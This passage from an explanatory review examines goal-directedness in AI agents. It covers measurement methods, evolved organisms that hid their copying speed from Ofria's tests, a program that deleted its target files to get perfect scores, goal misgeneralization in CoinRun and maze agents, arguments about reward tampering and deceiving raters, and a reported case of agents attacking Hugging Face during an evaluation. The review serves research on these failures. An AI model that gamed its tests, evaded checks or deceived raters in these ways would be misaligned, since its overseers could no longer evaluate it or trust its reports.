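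Richens and colleagues also prove that some instructed agents are exceptions. If an agent pursues only the immediate results of its next action, its choices may reveal nothing useful about the probabilities, even if it always chooses the best action.

The theorem gives less support to the structural view than its title suggests. It relies only on the agent's choices, so it would apply equally to a huge table listing the right action for every history and every goal. Such a table contains a world model in the sense that someone could work one out from it, but the table doesn't use that model to choose actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one implicitly. The Sokoban studies show more about the inside of an agent, because they found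 parts that represent moves and changed what the player did by altering those parts.

### A classifier for goal-directedness

Taking a network apart is slow work, and it would be convenient to have an instrument that reads goal-directedness from internal activity. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, made an early attempt. Their definition compares two ways of producing a strategy π. One is to choose a reward function at random and find a strategy that does well on it, and the other is to choose the strategy itself at random. The goal-directedness of π is

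G(π) = P(π | chosen for a random reward) / P(π | chosen at random).

Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a large system, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of strategies from each source. If the classifier gives a strategy probability p of coming from the first source, then G is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 makes G equal to 4. A second version compares *sparse* rewards, which depend on only a few events, with rewards for everything. Xu and Rivera expect strategies for sparse rewards to look further ahead.

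The test of the method used 10,000 small artificial environments, each with 10 states and 4 actions. The most useful clue was how often a strategy left the agent in the same state, which happened less with strategies chosen for a reward. That clue would mislead an observer of generation 10 of Mitchell's robots, where the best robot mostly stood still because it tended to lose points by moving.

Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and others, the "sparse" copies, from only one. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their internal activity. Among copies trained on a different set of problems, the classifier rated those that had learned from one token as most likely to be sparse, followed by those that had learned from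 ten tokens and then those that had learned from every token.

So the classifier detects something that carries over between datasets, but that may only be a trace of the copies' training. The experiment assumes that sparse training makes a language model more goal-directed, and Xu and Rivera acknowledge that there is no agreed ground truth to check against. They also describe the method inconsistently, calling the chosen tokens random in one place and the last ones in the text in another. They call the results preliminary. Networks that play Sokoban would make a better test, because there is separate evidence that they plan, and researchers could check whether the classifier's rating rises during training as the plans appear.

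## Reading the goals of evolved and trained AI agents

Most people who use an AI agent cannot take its network apart, as researchers did with the Sokoban players. They may know the score its makers bred or trained it on, but they can go wrong if they infer its goal from that score, for example by concluding that Robby is after cans because Mitchell gave points for cans. An agent may earn its points in a way nobody intended, or it may do what its makers intended only until conditions change.

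### High scores by unintended means

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. They chose the best from over 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such cases occur.

In work from 1994, Karl Sims evolved both the bodies and the controllers of simulated creatures made of blocks. To get them to move across land, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground in a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. His first attempts produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

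Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted networks that could learn during their own lives which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were food every generation so that no network could inherit the answer. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and did not use most of their sensor input. The researchers had always presented food and poison alternately, and these networks treated each object as the opposite of the last one.

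Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy faster. Whenever one mutated, he measured its copying rate in a separate test environment so that he could remove it if it had sped up. The rates levelled off, then started rising again. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying at all.

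Each researcher then changed the set-up. The table shows what an observer using each of the three kinds of description would expect from a creature that had already evolved.

| The change | Stored rules | Selection history | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims lets creatures settle before scoring starts | It falls over before its speed counts, then scores little | Falling spread because it gave speed that counted; it no longer does, so it should die out | It wants to travel, so it finds another way to move |
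| Ellefsen and colleagues mix food and poison at random | It is right about half the time | Alternating spread because it led to food; it now often fails at that | It wants food, so it starts to look at the objects |
| Ofria varies the test inputs | It no longer recognizes the test, so it copies quickly and he removes it | Halting spread because it got mutants through the test; other ways through should now spread | It wants to hide its speed, so it finds another way to hide |

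In every row, the stored rules correctly predict what the individual creature does. Predictions based on the goal are wrong for the individual, since none of these creatures could work out a new method, but they are more accurate for later generations. After Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their copying. One that did them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test. To stop this, Ofria had to track copying rates along whole lines of descent. As in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, what adapts is the creature together with the process that breeds it.

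Even for later generations, the goal has to be the score as written, not what the researcher intended. Krcah scored creatures on how high their centre of gravity rose, hoping that they would jump, and sometimes got tall towers that stood still. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole and tipped over, which swung the foot of the pole into the air. An observer who knew only that Krcah wanted jumping would have predicted the wrong behaviour in both cases.

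A perfect score for the intended result can also mislead. Grabowski and colleagues evolved organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, with a penalty for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to take one step too many. In one run, an organism stopped exactly at the end because it had evolved to count its steps. Reaching the end and taking that number of steps were the same thing on this trail, so the score could not distinguish them. On a longer trail, the organism would presumably stop short.

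### Targets and proxies that coincide

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the adjustment to the network after an action is

change in connection strengths = α × R × ∇ log π(action | situation)

Here α is the step size, R is the reward that followed the action, and the last term is the direction of change that makes that action more likely in the same situation. The reward affects the network only as a number.

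Suppose one trainer rewards an agent for reaching a coin and another rewards an identical agent for reaching the end of the level. The coin is always at the end, so both agents get the same reward every time. If both runs also use the same random numbers, they produce identical networks, so one network can't have the goal of reaching the coin while the other has the goal of reaching the end of the level. If someone then moves the coin, the network's behavior depends on which features were easiest to learn, not on what the trainers intended.

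Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported the first experiments designed to show this failure. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. The levels varied, but in training the coin always sat next to a wall at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with the coin placed at random. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

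In CoinRun, the rule captured what the researchers wanted, but the agent scored badly on it once the coin moved. Sims's and Krcah's creatures, by contrast, scored well on a rule that didn't capture what the researchers wanted. Langosco and colleagues call a failure *goal misgeneralization* if the agent keeps its skills in the new conditions but appears to use them for something else. If the CoinRun agent had run into the first obstacle, that would have been a failure of capability.

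In this game, agents went for the coin far more often when it was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. Even the original agents were not wholly indifferent to coins, since they missed them somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have.

"The end of the level" is still ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

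Two maze experiments tested other coincidences. In one, the agent kept heading for the top right corner instead of the cheese, as in the maze that Mini and colleagues studied. Here the agent still relied on the location until the region in which the cheese could appear was quite large. In the other, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Neither choice was a mistake by the standard of its training, which had always rewarded colour and shape together.

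The proxy need not coincide with the target perfectly. In a maze with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The number of chests it could open was therefore at most

min(keys collected, chests reached).

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent usually made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though the delay reduced its reward as measured in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to seek keys partly because they come up more often than opened chests, so each one gives earlier feedback.

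Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, though with weaker evidence. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, gave competent answers to questions its developers did not intend it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats a conjecture that the model may have learned to be informative without the limits its developers wanted. The paper also explains that the distinction between skills and goals matters in practice because, if an agent plans with a faulty idea of what is good, giving it a better model of the world may make it pursue the wrong thing more effectively.

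### Wanting keys or being used to them

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent in the maze as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. But picking up a key was never a mistake in training, so training could have built a habit of approaching keys without giving the agent a goal. The test doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because an agent that wanted keys for their own sake would keep collecting them after they became useless, and so would an agent acting from habit, as in the devaluation experiments with rats.

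The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. This seems to favour habit, since an agent that wanted keys and understood the display would know that it already had these. But one could also say that the agent wanted keys and mistook the display for more of them, much as Robby might bend down for a bottle.

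A very simple habit doesn't explain this behavior either. The mazes were new, and walls often stand between an agent and a key, so the agent couldn't just walk towards anything key-shaped. It had to find a route, and this skill is the main evidence for a goal. The evidence supports saying that the agent reliably gets to keys whether or not they can open anything. Saying that it *wants* keys suggests more, such as that it would push a block aside or learn a new trick to reach one, and nobody tested this.

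Langosco and colleagues admit that other aims could explain the behaviour in each of their games. They try to make the word "goal" precise using Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. On their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent scores badly in the new environment but its moves still fit the agent models better than the device models.

They tested this definition in a small grid where any open square could be the goal. When a strategy kept going to the old location of a goal that had moved, the agent model scored 14.1 and the device model 30 (lower is better), which put the probability of an agent close to 100%. When a strategy had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere, the scores were 72 and 69, which put the probability at about 7%. The method distinguished the two failures as intended, but they say the definition has limited practical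 use because the likelihood of each possible goal is hard to specify in advance and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments. For keys and chests, use of the word "goal" still depends on a person's judgement of what the agent seems to be doing.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that aims to keep an agent's worst shortfall from the best possible score small. To confirm that low-scoring agents were competently pursuing a proxy, the researchers had to define the proxy, which again proved difficult, this time in the keys and chests task. They used the average number of keys the agent carried. At most three chests were within reach in the relevant levels, so carrying more than three keys suggested that the agent cared too much about keys. This is a sensible check on whether the agent kept its skills, but an agent with a strong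 habit of collecting keys would also carry too many.

### Reward and aim

If agents can learn to go for the corner or the keys, they might also learn to go for the reward itself. Some people who worry about AI have imagined a capable agent seizing control of the program that computes its score. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should not expect this by default.

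1. In the common training methods, reward is what the training program uses to adjust the network. It makes some actions more likely in some situations.
2. What the agent comes to care about therefore depends on what it was responding to when it did something that earned a reward. A robot rewarded for putting away trash was probably responding to trash.
3. Unless the robot has already acted on the thought that an action would bring reward, training has no such thought to strengthen.
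4. A robot that cares about trash and understands its training even has a reason to leave the reward counter alone. If it gave itself points for pressing a button, training would turn it into a robot that presses buttons.

He concludes that trained agents probably won't value reward above everything else. Robby, which has no sensor for points, is the clearest possible case.

CoinRun provides some support from an agent trained with an explicit estimate of reward. The training method, like many others, uses an *actor*, which picks the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The coin made no noticeable difference, but the estimates were much higher near the end of the level. In the levels with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was typically highest just before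 the wall, but the actor moved straight past that point. So the critic had learned a proxy for the reward, and the actor didn't follow the critic's estimates.

One reply to Turner is that some programs do choose actions based on the reward they predict. MuZero, a game-playing program DeepMind described in 2019, learns to predict rewards and searches for moves that should lead to more of them. Its predictions can still fail to match what the trainer wanted, as the CoinRun critic's did. But the claim that nothing in the agent refers to reward is false for programs like MuZero.

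Another reply is that training on a score can penalize any aim except getting a high score. Every proxy for the score differs from it in some situation, so a trainer who keeps adding new situations will eventually penalize an agent for following the proxy. Ajeya Cotra made a similar argument in 2022 about future systems that understand how people train and rate them. If the raters make mistakes, a system that works out what they will reward does better than one that is simply honest.

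Turner's third step is an answer to this, because training can only strengthen what the agent already does. It works well for an agent like the one in CoinRun, which did not know it was being trained. It is less convincing for a language model that has read thousands of pages about reinforcement learning, because such a model could think of a high score without having stumbled on it by trial and error. For that model, the argument shows that reward need not become the goal, but it does not show that this outcome is unlikely.

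Tampering with a score is not good evidence of an aim either. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which programs earned fitness by producing output close to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring test gave every program full marks when the files were missing. Blind mutation and recombination had produced that program, although from the outside it looks like an agent that has seized its reward counter. Most of the programs that benefited had done nothing at all.

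### Biological evolution as a precedent

People who expect trained agents to end up with unintended goals often cite humans as an example. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies, yet people care about food, sex and friendship, and many use contraception. Langosco and colleagues make this comparison and cite an observation by Singh and colleagues that an agent with limited experience or computing power often achieves a higher true score by pursuing a proxy. For example, an animal that eats when it is hungry doesn't have to calculate how each meal affects its expected number of descendants.

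Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, criticized the comparison in essays from 2023. One of his objections is that people today form their tastes in the modern environment, whereas the agent in CoinRun finished its training before anyone moved the coin. A person who likes ice cream was born in a world with ice cream, ate some and found it rewarding. Pope sees this less as misgeneralization than as an ordinary result of rewarding someone for eating ice cream, and he concludes that AI developers should be careful about what they reward.

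Pope also argues that training is more like the learning within a single life than like evolution. Genes build a brain that learns, along with circuits that reward it for things like sugar and warmth, and the brain then acquires most of its values by learning. Evolution cannot correct a particular thought, whereas gradient descent adjusts the connections that produce thoughts.

He also objects to using human history to predict a sudden jump in AI abilities. For most of history, nearly everything a person learned was lost when they died, until culture allowed each generation to build on the last. AI training has no similar loss to overcome, so he sees no reason to expect a similar jump. This objection concerns how abilities grow, and bears only indirectly on what an agent will want.

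Defenders of the comparison can grant much of this, because they only need to show that selecting hard for one thing can produce agents that pursue another. The difference between genes and brains may explain why this happened to people, but it doesn't rule it out elsewhere. Defenders can also reply that choosing what to reward was no harder for evolution than it is for a trainer. Evolution rewarded sweetness because sweetness went with nutrition, and a trainer who rewards coins at the end of a level makes the same sort of mistake.

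This reply seems right, though it no longer depends on evolution. In CoinRun, gradient descent acted directly on the network, with no learning process in between, and a proxy still appeared. Robby also resembles the trained network more than a human being, since Mitchell's algorithm set its responses directly and gave it no way to learn. The networks that Ellefsen and colleagues evolved are more like people, because they were meant to learn during their lifetimes.

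Pope's practical point also holds, within limits. Trainers have control that natural selection lacked, and moving a few coins made a large difference. But they had to know that the coin's position was the problem, and the maze required much more variety. Human evolution is one case, with an unusual two-level structure, so it can't show how often trained agents will acquire the wrong goal.

### Effort and ability in language models

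A language model usually gets its goal in words, in a prompt. If it does the job badly, it may have lacked the ability or it may not have made full use of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

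GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score for its capabilities − random score).

A model that uses all of its capabilities scores 1, even if it is not very capable, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

The tasks involve blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10%, so averaging four readings of the same block halves the typical error. To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers also gave it a separate task of just estimating the height of a single block. They fed its errors into a simulation that always picks the two blocks that seem tallest, which gives the best score the model's capabilities allow.

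With five blocks, two chosen at random have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest have an average total height of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough that it should average 17 cm, but it actually averages 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

Three other tasks were harder. In one, the model received all the measurements and had to plan two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and stray passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared among the updates. The last combined building with measuring. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task and setting.

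Most models fell short of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that required measuring, though the difference was within the margin of error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and three readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but went on to build a poor tower.

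The measure captures something other than skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the design, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. The models ranked in a similar order across all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also broadly similar in a test of whether they would rebuild a 15-block tower after it fell. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

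It is less clear that the missing effort shows a weak goal. Developers also train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these aims could conflict with careful measuring. A model that stops early may therefore be pursuing brevity effectively. The score is also accurate only if the short exercises bring out everything a model can do. If the model was careless in those exercises too, its score is too high. Everitt and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length, which often invented the environment's replies, so the figures are a poor guide to the models of 2026.

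Robby would be hard to score in this way. In any given situation it does the only thing it can do, so it has no measuring skill that it sometimes fails to use.

### Beliefs, choices and stated reasons

Two studies from 2026 look inside a language model as it moves through a grid. Both use GPT-OSS-20B, whose connection strengths OpenAI made public in 2025. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the model had to reach a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance, which is some evidence that it was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

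The researchers then put a key in the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. This resembles the keys-and-chests agent, but nobody had rewarded this model for collecting keys in these grids. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress from descriptions of games. Three-quarters of its mistaken moves went towards the key, but only about 3% of its moves were mistakes. "It wants keys" would be a poor description of the model, because it left the useless key alone in about five runs out of six.

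Some of the model's other mistakes may have come from false beliefs. The researchers trained a classifier to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. This is a reason not to count every wrong move as evidence against the model having the goal. However, changing the relevant activity in a single layer of the network did not change what the model did, so the reconstructed map may not be the one that guides its moves.

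Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, try to recover the model's preferences as well as its beliefs. They fitted a value g to each state of the grid so that the model's moves tended to lead to states of higher value. They then measured how far each actual move fell short of the best one, given what the model seemed to believe:

gap = max<sub>a</sub> E[g(state after a)] − E[g(state after the actual move)]

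E averages over the places where the model might think it is. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning improved the fit between the model's moves and its apparent beliefs and preferences. Judging by the classifiers, it did not make the model's representation of the grid more precise, since the reconstructed location became vaguer.

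The preferences are the weak part. The fitted values predicted 45.2% of moves in states kept out of the fitting, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions, so some of the "gap" may only mean that the values are wrong. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure. In three cases they report, the model's output correctly stated that a wall blocked a direction, and the model then moved that way.

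They also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. The text announced a choice at an identifiable point in 753 decisions, and in all but one of these the preference had settled earlier, usually by hundreds of words or word-pieces. The written reasoning did influence the choice, because when they transplanted reasoning from another decision, the model's choice followed it. But the announcement usually comes too late to be a reliable guide to when and why the model chose.

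These results give some support to the advice in *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI. It recommends that researchers define words such as "deception" or "self-preservation" by what an observer could see. It also recommends that they write down two to five other explanations, such as role-play, confusion or plain instruction-following, before they conclude anything about intent.

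In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated why OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. The attack alone did not show whether the agents were trying to steal the answers or to find out how the test scored them. METR examined their reasoning as well as their behaviour, and judged that they seemed mainly interested in the scoring.
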